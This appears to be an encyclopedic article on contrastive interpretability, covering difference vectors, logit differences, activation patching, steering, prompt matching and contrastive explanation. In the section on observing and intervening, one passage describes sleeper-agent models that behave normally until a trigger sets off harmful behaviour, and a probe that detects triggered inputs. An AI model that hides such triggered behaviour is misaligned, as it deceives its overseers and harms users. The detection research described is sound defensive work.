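# Contrastive interpretability: explaining a neural network by comparing two conditions

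## What is compared, and the background needed

Contrastive interpretability is a family of methods for studying what happens inside a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network under two conditions that differ in one chosen respect, saves the numbers it computes in each, and studies where the two sets differ. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of the work concerns language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants.

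*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026), for example, compares two prompts given to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from Microsoft. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child", and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Changing one adjective changed the subject from a food to an animal. The next-word probabilities show this only in part. After the cold prompt, the model gives the first piece of "shivering" a probability of 44.7%, but after the hot prompt, its top two candidates are "too" (8.8%) and "more" (8.0%), which fit a food or an animal equally well.

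A researcher can also compare any of the values that the model computes internally in the two runs. For each prompt, Phi-2 computes a vector at "dog" and another at "was" in every layer. When it passes information from "dog" to "was", it computes how much weight to give that information. Each part of each layer produces its own output.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments, such as the "sh" in "shivering". Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector called its embedding. The model starts by looking up the embedding of the token at each position in the prompt. In Phi-2, each embedding has 2,560 entries.

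The model then passes them through a stack of layers, 32 in Phi-2. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the update for a standard layer in a form that simplifies to

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, h_0 is the embedding, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and of its MLP block. Because every update is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the layers have written so far.

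Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To score position j for position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, which gives one number, and divides by a constant. It turns the scores for i into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. It then applies a linear map to this sum and adds the result to the stream at i. In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

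An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

By these rules, the two runs in the hot-dog pair are identical at "The" in every layer, since the prompts are the same up to that point. They differ from the start at "hot" and "cold". At "dog" the embedding is the same in both prompts, so the difference before the first layer is exactly zero. Any later difference there must have come through attention from the adjective, the only earlier position where the prompts differ.

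In the standard layout, the MLP block works on the stream after attention has added its output, whereas in Phi-2 attention and the MLP block work on the same incoming stream in parallel. The sum above holds for both designs, so Tuomi could separate attention outputs from MLP outputs in the same way in all the models.

After the last layer, the model uses the output matrix W_U, also called the unembedding matrix, to turn the final vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. W_U holds one vector w_t for each token t, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · w_t. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Models also rescale the vector before each block and before applying W_U, which is called layer normalisation. If this rescaling is held fixed for a given input, each component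 adds its own contribution to each logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition term by term.

### The logit difference

Many experiments need a single number for how strongly the model favours one answer over another. They usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus the logit of the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

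Softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, so the logit difference between two tokens equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. After "The cold dog was", Phi-2 assigns a probability of 0.447 to the start of "shivering" and 0.036 to "shaking". The ratio is about 12.4, so the logit difference is about 2.5. A difference of zero would mean the two tokens were equally likely, and a negative difference would mean "shaking" was more likely.

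*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference over the probability because most effects of changing an activation add up in logits but become distorted in probabilities. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that some change inside the model adds 2 to the logit difference. The probability of the first answer rises from 50% to 88% if the logit difference starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. The internal change is the same size in both cases, but the probability makes the second look negligible.

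Researchers can also use the logit difference to check that a model distinguishes the two prompts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) pairs a positive prompt with a copy that differs only by a negating word such as "not", each with its own correct one-word answer. If the model handles negation, the logit difference between those two answers should be positive on one prompt and negative on the other.

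The logit difference compares two tokens within one run. The difference vector, which most of the later methods use, compares two runs.

### Notation for a contrast

Call the two conditions A and B. Let h_A be an activation under condition A and h_B the activation from the same layer and position under condition B. The difference vector is

d = h_A − h_B

Swapping the conditions turns d into −d. In the hot-dog pair, with the hot prompt as A, d adds whatever the hot prompt has more of at that point.

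As a made-up example with three-entry vectors, let h_A = (5, 2, 1) and h_B = (5, −1, 1), so d = (0, 3, 0). Suppose the output matrix holds the vector (2, 0, 0) for the word "not" and (1, 1, 0) for "tasty". Then "not" scores 10 under both conditions, while "tasty" scores 7 under A and 4 under B, so "not" ranks first in both runs. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives 0 for "not" and 3 for "tasty". Scoring d directly gives the same result because the output matrix acts linearly.

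Because the residual stream is additive, the difference after layer ℓ is the difference between the embeddings plus, for each layer up to ℓ, the difference between the two attention outputs and the difference between the two MLP outputs. A researcher can therefore list how much each component contributed to d. This list can mislead, since a late MLP block may produce very different outputs in the two runs only because an early attention head changed its inputs.

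A condition may also consist of many prompts, in which case d is the mean activation under A minus the mean under B. If the prompts come in matched pairs, this equals the average of the pairwise differences. If they do not, d can still be computed, but the two sets will differ in more than the feature of interest. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) computes its directions this way from residual-stream activations at the last token of each prompt, then scales the result to length one, which keeps the direction of d and discards its size.

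### Four things to do with a contrast

1. Read the difference. The researcher multiplies d by the output matrix to see which tokens it favours. For the hot-dog pair they are food words, as Tuomi found.
2. Swap activations between runs. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with the one saved from the other prompt, and lets the run continue. This is activation patching, and the change in the output, often measured as a logit difference, indicates how much that activation matters.
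3. Add the difference to a run. The researcher adds a multiple of d to the activations while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αd, where the number α sets the strength. Used in this way d is a steering vector.
4. Compare operators estimated under each condition. An operator here is a matrix that describes how one set of activations maps onto or interacts with another. The researcher estimates it once under A and once under B, and compares the two matrices.

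An operator can capture differences between conditions that d misses. Suppose a single attention head's queries and keys are single numbers, each either +1 or −1. Under condition A, the key always matches the query, so the pairs are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), equally often. Under condition B, the key never matches the query, so the pairs are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), equally often. The average query and the average key are both zero under each condition, so subtracting averages gives zero. But the average product of query and key is +1 under A and −1 under B, a difference of 2. Only an operator captures this difference in how queries and keys are paired.

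Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this with full vectors. Holding the other features fixed, they average the products of queries and keys over many cases in which one chosen feature matches, do the same for cases in which it does not, and subtract one matrix from the other. Another kind of operator maps between layers. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits a linear map that predicts the residual stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one. The fit tests whether a particular feature passes between two places in a roughly linear way, without assuming that the whole network is linear. A researcher can fit one such map per condition and check whether the two agree.

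### Observing and intervening

Reading a difference and comparing operators are observations, in which the researcher lets both runs finish without interfering and does arithmetic on saved activations. Swapping and adding are interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation partway through a run and the rest of the computation uses the changed value.

Observing activations can show that they carry a distinction, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from activations. A probe can succeed by detecting information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later computation uses. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* measures probes by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example of one condition above a random example of the other. An AUC of 1.000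 means that a flat boundary separates the two conditions without error, but it does not show whether any later computation depends on that separation.

A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can use a direction in a model's activations even if we don't know whether that direction drives the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's team took the difference in mean activations between prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and prompts in which it answers no. The resulting direction picked out triggered inputs with an AUC above 99%.

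A claim about mechanism needs an intervention. If changing an activation changes the output in the predicted way, the activation has a causal influence on the output. This is stronger evidence than an observed difference in activations alone, but it is not a full explanation, because an added vector may alter several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

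Researchers often observe first and then intervene, because observation takes little compute and narrows the search. Tuomi uses the reading to find places worth patching. Lee and colleagues compared their matrices, then swapped the parts of two keys that the comparison had identified. In a small trained attention head, this moved the attention from one token to the other. Swapping randomly chosen parts of the same size moved it much less.

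Contrastive interpretability is easy to confuse with two related subjects. The first is contrastive learning, a training method in which a network learns to give similar inputs similar representations and dissimilar inputs different ones. Contrastive interpretability leaves the network's weights unchanged. The second is the comparison of two models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) applies the same subtraction to a model and a further-trained copy of it, given the same text. This shows what the extra training changed rather than how one model handles two different inputs.

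## Deciding whether to compare two conditions or analyse one

A researcher can also study a model under a single condition by saving its activations and trying to describe everything in them. Comparing two conditions takes more work because the researcher has to choose the second one, and the result leaves out whatever the two share. The reasons to compare anyway come partly from the philosophy of explanation and partly from statistics.

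### Facts and foils

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and the same words can express several such questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate an apple rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. It can also mean why he ate it rather than refusing it, in which case the answer has to give his motives. In this theory, a why-question has three parts: the fact to be explained, a contrast class containing that fact and its alternatives, and a relevance relation, which settles what kind of reason the questioner wants.

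A good answer favours the fact over its alternatives, but it need not make the fact likely. In an example from Van Fraassen, an event and nine rivals each start with a probability of 9.9%. Given the answer, the event's probability falls to 9.0% and each rival's falls to about 0.001%. The event is now slightly less likely than before, but about 9,000 times as likely as any one rival. A logit difference captures this kind of change, because the natural logarithm of the ratio between the event's probability and a rival's rises from 0 to about 9.1.

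Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that the foil determines which of an event's many causes explain it. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. The government's failure to store food might explain that. On Lipton's account, the answer should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil case. If Smith developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis.

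A rival account explains why P happened without using a foil, then adds that P ruled out Q. Lipton objects that any explanation of P would then explain equally well why P happened rather than any foil it excludes. For example, high altitude can explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race if Johnson runs well at altitude and Christie doesn't, but it can't explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is also an altitude specialist.

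Lipton likens the search for such a cause to a controlled experiment. Ideally we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he never had paresis, but nobody can observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead. A researcher studying a neural network can get closer to this ideal by running the same weights on both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The comparison also holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the researcher doesn't know about. But Lipton adds that real cases seldom differ in only one cause. The same is true of prompts, so researchers need rules for matching them.

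Lipton's example of a smoking car shows why comparing two conditions may be more useful than listing more causes of one. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, so removing one might stop the car. We find the fault by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Switching off part of a language model could likewise break it, since the model may need that part to produce any sensible text.

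In interpretability, the foil can be an answer the model did not give, as in a logit difference, or a second run on another prompt, as in a difference vector.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part that both conditions share and a part specific to each:

h_A = s + a

h_B = s + b

Then d = h_A − h_B = a − b. The shared part s cancels however large it is, even if we don't know what it represents. In the hot-dog pair, s would include whatever Phi-2 computes the same way in both runs from "dog" and "was".

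s cancels exactly only if it has the same size in both runs. If s is 10% larger under A than under B, 0.1s remains in d, which can exceed a − b when s is large. You also can't tell from d alone which condition the difference comes from. Along a single direction, a = 3 and b = 0 give the same d as a = 0 and b = −3.

Subtraction also changes the amount of noise, meaning variation from prompt to prompt that has nothing to do with the feature under study. Take one entry of the activation vector, and let its variance be σ² under each condition. Let r be the correlation between its values in the two runs, across many pairs of prompts. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here equals rσ². So

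Var(h_A − h_B) = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

This variance is smaller than σ², the variance of one activation, only when 2(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r must exceed one half. If s, a and b vary independently, and a and b have equal variances, then r is the share of each activation's variance that comes from s. In that case, subtraction reduces noise only if the shared part varies more than each specific part. In the made-up cases below, a single activation always has a variance of 10.

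| Variance of s | Variance of a, and of b | r | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 18 |

The threshold of one half matters when a researcher is choosing whether to look for a feature in d or in h_A alone. If the question is about the difference itself, the researcher has to subtract anyway, and any positive correlation reduces the variance of the difference. Averaging over n pairs divides that variance by n. With r = 0.9, the variance is 2, so 50 pairs give a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2. With unrelated prompts, r = 0 and the variance is 20, so the same precision takes 500 prompts per condition.

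Subtraction helps even when r is low, because activations often contain a large offset that barely changes from prompt to prompt. A constant offset doesn't affect r, since it has no variance, but it cancels out in d.

### Testing explanations with and without a foil

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) ran an early test of whether a foil improves explanations of a language model's next word. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Saliency methods, which score each input word by its influence on the prediction, usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. The contrastive scores pick out "dog" as evidence for "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

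Yin and Neubig adapted three saliency methods. Gradient norm measures how sharply the model's output score responds to small changes in a word's embedding. Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Erasure sets the embedding to zero and measures how much the output score falls. The contrastive versions apply the same methods to the predicted word's score minus the foil's score. If erasing "dog" lowered the score for "barking" by 3 and the score for "crying" by 1, the contrastive score of "dog" would be 2.

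To check the explanations against known answers, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". For 12 of its 67 sets, they wrote rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, which is "teenagers" in this example. Then they measured how highly each method ranked that word. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

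| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did better in every row, but random scores reached 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo, so most of the methods were not far above chance.

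The effect of the contrast also varies widely between grammatical rules, which the averages don't show. In Yin and Neubig's full results, the contrastive version of gradient × input raised the score from 0.47 to 0.79 when GPT-2 had to match a pronoun's gender to a name about three tokens back. When GPT-2 had to match a noun to the determiner directly before it, the contrast lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.60. The ordinary version tends to highlight the last word, which is the right one in this case. Where GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability, neither version was clearly better.

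They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, over 4,000 trials. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with gradient × input, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure. This gain of about 1.5 points only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). The effect on the students' opinions was larger. They rated 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful, and 64.9% of the contrastive ones. The task suited contrastive explanations because it asked for a choice between two words.

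### The case for analysing one condition

To survey a single condition, a researcher needs a way to break activations into parts without naming the parts in advance. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations over a large body of text. It learns a dictionary of vectors, often many thousands, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call the vectors features and work out afterwards what each one represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

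A survey of this kind can find things that nobody thought to contrast. *Position* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders may do worse than simpler methods at acting on concepts the researcher already knows, but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. An auditor could use them to look for an unsuspected concept that biases a model's outputs, or for a spurious correlation in a model that predicts health outcomes. A contrast is little help here, because the auditor would have to know the concept before writing the prompts.

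Analysing one condition also covers the processing that both conditions share, which a comparison can remove. For example, comparing a prompt about the capital of France with one about the capital of Italy may show where the model represents the country. But in both runs the model must also identify the request for a capital and retrieve one. To the extent that it does this the same way in both, subtracting one run from the other removes it. A researcher who wants to know how the model recalls facts at all needs to study this shared processing.

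Choosing contrasts can also skew what a whole field discovers. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that methods relying on labels or contrastive prompts favour concepts that people can easily annotate, such as tense, pronoun use or language. They imagine a model that reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For middle-income jobs, such as accounting, the answer depends on the person's gender. A researcher who contrasts lawyers with painters will find that occupation matters but have no reason to suspect that gender does too. Even contrasting men with women will show little change in the answers if all the biographies describe lawyers.

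Goyal and colleagues propose keeping the comparison but defining the groups by the model's behaviour. In the salary example, sorting the biographies by the model's probability of answering yes gives four groups. They then train an encoder to compress the activations into a few coordinates, so that changing a single coordinate is enough to move between certain groups. On synthetic data with known causes, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true causes, depending on the setting. Two baselines without the single-coordinate constraint scored between 0.60 and 0.86. The method's guarantee holds only if a single change is in fact enough, which they could not verify when they studied how a real model refuses requests. Researchers also still have to choose which behaviour to explain.

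### How far to trust a learned dictionary

The quality of a survey depends on its dictionary, and training the same autoencoder twice can give different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that an autoencoder can perform well without reproducible features.

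This is less damaging than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Some of the instability arose because autoencoders trained from different seeds could find the same low-dimensional subspace but split it into different features.

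A difference vector depends on the choice of prompts but not on a random seed, since the same model and prompts always give the same vector.

In a preliminary experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, researchers compared how autoencoder features and difference-of-means directions affect a model. They worried that autoencoder features might reflect the training text more than the model's own computation, and reasoned that a model should be more sensitive to changes along directions it actually uses. In Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, they took the difference of mean activations between two sets of thirty matched prompts (English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female). On new prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at an early layer towards one of these directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network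 moved.

The difference-of-means directions produced a strong response after much smaller rotations than the autoencoder features. In most cases, the autoencoder features behaved like random directions. The result held when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, measured the change in output probabilities, or intervened at a later layer. In Qwen, rotating about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

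The researchers may go too far in taking this as evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders find the features a model computes with. A shift from English to Mandarin probably combines many features, while each autoencoder direction stands for one, so the larger response could partly reflect a broader change. The experiment also used only three contrasts, all of the easily labelled kind that Goyal and colleagues warn about. It gives good reason to prefer a contrast for a concept one can already name, but provides little evidence about subtler concepts.

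### A rule for choosing

A researcher needs a foil when the question is about a difference between two alternatives that they can name before starting. Examples include why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome", where the runs on "hot dog" and "cold dog" separate, and whether an activation distinguishes a request that the model refuses from a similar one that it accepts. For these questions, a list of everything active in a single run would mostly contain things common to both alternatives.

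A survey suits questions about what is present, such as which concepts a model represents when it reads medical records, or what unsuspected factors might be influencing its decisions. It also suits questions about mechanisms that all the likely foils would share.

A researcher who wants to explain why a model produced one output rather than another, but doesn't know which foil to use, can try many. Yin and Neubig tried 10,000 common words as foils for each of 80 target words, and grouped the foils for which GPT-2 relied on similar evidence. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female forms. This took 800 million explanations and about 48 hours on eight GPUs.

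When the researcher knows which alternatives to compare but not which features separate them, it makes sense to survey the network's features first and then contrast the alternatives. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, did this with an image classifier. For each class, they extracted ten visual concepts from the network's activations without labels, then measured how much each concept contributed to the logit difference between that class and a second class, the foil. One concept was very important for recognising beagles in general but did little to separate them from English foxhounds, because it raised the scores of both breeds. Another was evidence for the foxhound, although an ordinary, single-class ranking would have listed it as a beagle concept. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking changed the logit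 difference more than deleting two random ones. The advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil.

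## Choosing and matching the two conditions

A difference vector reflects every difference between the two runs, including unintended ones. Tuomi wrote the hot-dog pair to separate a food from an animal, but the two prompts also differ in temperature. A researcher who overlooks such a confound may mistake it for the feature under study, so it is best to look for confounds before running the model.

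1. Name the feature in a short phrase, such as "whether the subject is food". Otherwise nobody can tell the intended differences from the unintended ones.
2. Write one prompt, then change as little of it as possible to change the feature.
3. List everything else that changed: the words themselves, the number of tokens, the grammar, the topic, the tone, the likely next word and the correct answer. Topic and answer labels are common confounds in data for steering vectors.
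4. Deal with each item on the list. Either rewrite the prompts so that they match on it, or use many pairs in which it varies independently of the feature, so that it averages out.

The third step is easy to cut short. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) compared literal and metaphorical uses of the same word, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". Because the verb is the same, both runs start from nearly the same activation at "crushed". But the second sentence also has an abstract subject, mentions a person and is sadder. The researchers measured how widely the changes in each word's activation were spread across a scale ranging from abrupt changes at single layers to gradual ones over many layers. The spread was wider for metaphors in all five models.

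They then ran two control comparisons. The first used ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity, such as "The knife cut the bread" and "The surgeon cut through the multiple layers of tissue". In the relevant layers of GPT-2 Medium, the average difference was −0.0005, against 0.017 for the metaphors. The second used sets of three sentences with the same meaning, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors differed from the literal sentence but not from each other. This makes meaning an unlikely explanation, but grammar could still explain the result, at least in this example, because both metaphors end in a noun and the literal sentence ends in an adjective.

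A small set of pairs can give a result with the wrong sign. Chakrabarti and colleagues measured how evenly the model's updates were spread over its layers. This measure was significantly lower for metaphors with 10 pairs (p = 0.003), but significantly higher with 25 pairs in the same model (p = 0.002).

Images are harder to match than text, where a single word can be changed and the rest left alone. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) generated a base image and used an editing model to make two versions, one with a happier person and one with a sadder person. They instructed the model to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same. Editing both versions is a sensible precaution, since any traces of editing should then appear in both. The researchers inspected every pair and regenerated those that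 failed, which were fewer than 5%.

*StateSwap* (2026) shows why an easily detected contrast can be a poor one. Its main pairs keep the question, options, language and answer key fixed, and change only whether the model should identify the correct option or eliminate the wrong ones. In preliminary tests with Chinese and English versions of the same instructions, the two conditions were easy to classify from shallow to deep layers. But the difference in language alone could explain this, whatever strategy the model used to answer.

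### Three rules for matching prompts

Tuomi gives three rules for pairs of prompts and illustrates them in Phi-2. Most examples list the tokens that the difference vector favours, with the top token at rank 0.

The first rule is to begin both prompts with the same few words. Phi-2's activation at the first token is about twenty times as long as at other tokens (941 against about 45 at layer 8), so even a trivial difference there can distort the result. The table shows what happened at layer 20 when Tuomi changed one capital letter. The last column gives the cosine between each difference vector and the one from the prompts with a shared opening (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

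| First prompt | Second prompt | Rank of best food word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hot dog was | The cold dog was | 3 | 0.85 |
| The hot dog was | the cold dog was | 12 | 0.64 |
| My grandmother said that the hot dog was | My grandmother said that the cold dog was | 0 | 1.00 |

The capital letter alone produced a difference vector of length 40, compared with 68 for the food contrast. The cosines show that the direction changed but not which direction is right, because one of the three versions is the reference. The food ranks are better evidence for using the shared opening. By layer 24 all three versions gave clear food words, so in Phi-2 the mismatch mainly affected the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top words at "was" were commercial ones such as "priced" and "sold", but they changed to food words when Tuomi added the opening.

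The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, because the model encodes position. If that isn't possible, a separate control can show whether length matters. Tuomi compared Nikola Tesla with an invented inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, whose name is seven tokens longer. An invented name of the same length as Tesla's gave much the same result. Tesla's side still produced words such as "alternating", and the other side produced mostly fragments of the invented name.

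The second rule is to read both runs at a position where they have the same token. Tuomi tested this with the prompt "I spent the whole afternoon reading the novel and found it extremely dull" and a version about watching a lecture. When both prompts ended in "dull", the difference at the last token gave "novels" and "literary" for the novel and "seminar" and "attendees" for the lecture as early as layer 4. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference vector at layer 1 had a length of 30, compared with 3 to 5 when both ended in "dull". Word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the list, and words related to the novel and the lecture appeared clearly only in the last few layers. The two adjectives mean almost the same thing, but the early layers process them as different tokens.

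Zeng and colleagues broke this rule in their text pairs. They read the activation at the last word of prompts such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged over 100 pairs. If every pair ends in the same two words, averaging doesn't remove the difference between those words. But the vectors carried more than the identity of two tokens, because they also changed the images the models generated. In one model, they had on average 84% of the effect of vectors derived from images. A mismatch at the read position may therefore be acceptable when the aim is to change the output, but it does more harm when the aim is to find where the model computes something.

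The third rule is to choose a position where both prompts have the same likely next token. Otherwise the difference may mostly reflect the two different predictions. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the contrast in the late layers gives place words such as "location" and "city" for the first prompt, and money words such as "denomination" and "pegged" for the second. At "is", the same contrast gives "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" for the first prompt, and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" for the second. A researcher should therefore read at "Japan" to study how the model represents the request, and at "is" to study the answer.

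The evidence for these rules is a handful of examples that Tuomi chose from several hundred readings as the most illustrative. Following the rules is an easy precaution, but the examples don't show how often breaking one would spoil a contrast.

### Averaging over several foils

Matching can't remove every difference between the two conditions. For example, any adjective that replaces "hot" in "hot dog" brings a meaning of its own. Tuomi therefore compares "hot dog" with several foils and averages the difference vectors. In this made-up example, each activation has four entries, which stand for food, heat, anger and size.

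| Comparison | Food | Heat | Anger | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot dog − cold dog | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| hot dog − angry dog | 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| hot dog − small dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 2.7 | −1 | 1 |

Food keeps its full value in the average because it differs in every comparison. Anger and size each differ in only one of the three comparisons, so they fall to a third. Heat mostly remains because "hot" appears in every comparison. All three foils are also animals, so the average can't separate being food from not being an animal.

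Tuomi used five foils: cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs. Compared with using one pair, averaging over these foils moved the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia-1.4B, and from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Phi-2, one pair had already put a food word at the top (rank 0), and averaging lowered the highest-ranked food word to rank 1.

The five difference vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.84. This is weaker evidence of a common food direction than it looks, because all five were computed from the same hot-dog activation. Even if the hot-dog activation and two foil activations were equally long and all perpendicular to each other, the two difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5.

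Averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the average foil from the target:

d = h_target − (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N)/N

Averaging over N foils reduces the random variation they contribute by a factor of √N, or about 2.2 for five foils. Adding foils does not remove effects peculiar to the target prompt. To remove those, the researcher has to vary the target and use many pairs. Brain-imaging researchers also use several control conditions to check that a response is specific to one task, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* recommends.

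### Subtracting an average of ordinary text

When a researcher has one prompt and no obvious foil, the same formula still works with an average taken from ordinary text. For "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", Tuomi averaged the activations at the same position in 100 English prose sentences of the same length and subtracted the result.

The top tokens for the average were words and punctuation that could appear almost anywhere, such as "the", "in" and commas. Subtracting the average removed what Phi-2 computes for English prose in general but left everything specific to this sentence, including the fact that "was" often precedes an adjective. At layer 20 the top words were still "not", "made" and "always". Food words appeared at layer 24, mixed with "better" and "easier", whereas with the hot–cold pair they had appeared from layer 8.

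The comparison sentences should resemble the target in style, because subtracting an average over assorted web text, which includes code and lists, leaves more noise. If the sentences also end in the same token as the target, the subtraction removes the part of the activation that reflects that token.

Some patching experiments create the second condition in a third way, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the original prompt.

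### The assumption behind subtraction

Even a perfectly matched pair can mislead, because subtraction assumes that adding a feature leaves the rest of the processing unchanged. Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks existed. In 1868 Franciscus Donders compared simple reactions with reactions that required a choice, and treated the extra time as the time needed to make the choice. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) describes this as the first use of subtraction to study thinking.

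Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 280 milliseconds to pick one of two buttons according to the light's colour. Subtraction gives 80 milliseconds for the choice. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, lists the assumptions behind this subtraction: the second task contains all of the first plus one new process, the shared part takes equally long in both, and the total time is the sum of the parts' durations. Psychologists call the assumption that the shared part stays the same "pure insertion". If people also spend 30 milliseconds longer looking at the light when they have to choose, the choice takes 50 milliseconds, but subtraction still gives 80.

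Donders had doubts too. Alexander and colleagues quote him as saying that if someone enters a room twice, from different sides, to do something there, they are unlikely to take the same amount of time before leaving by a third door.

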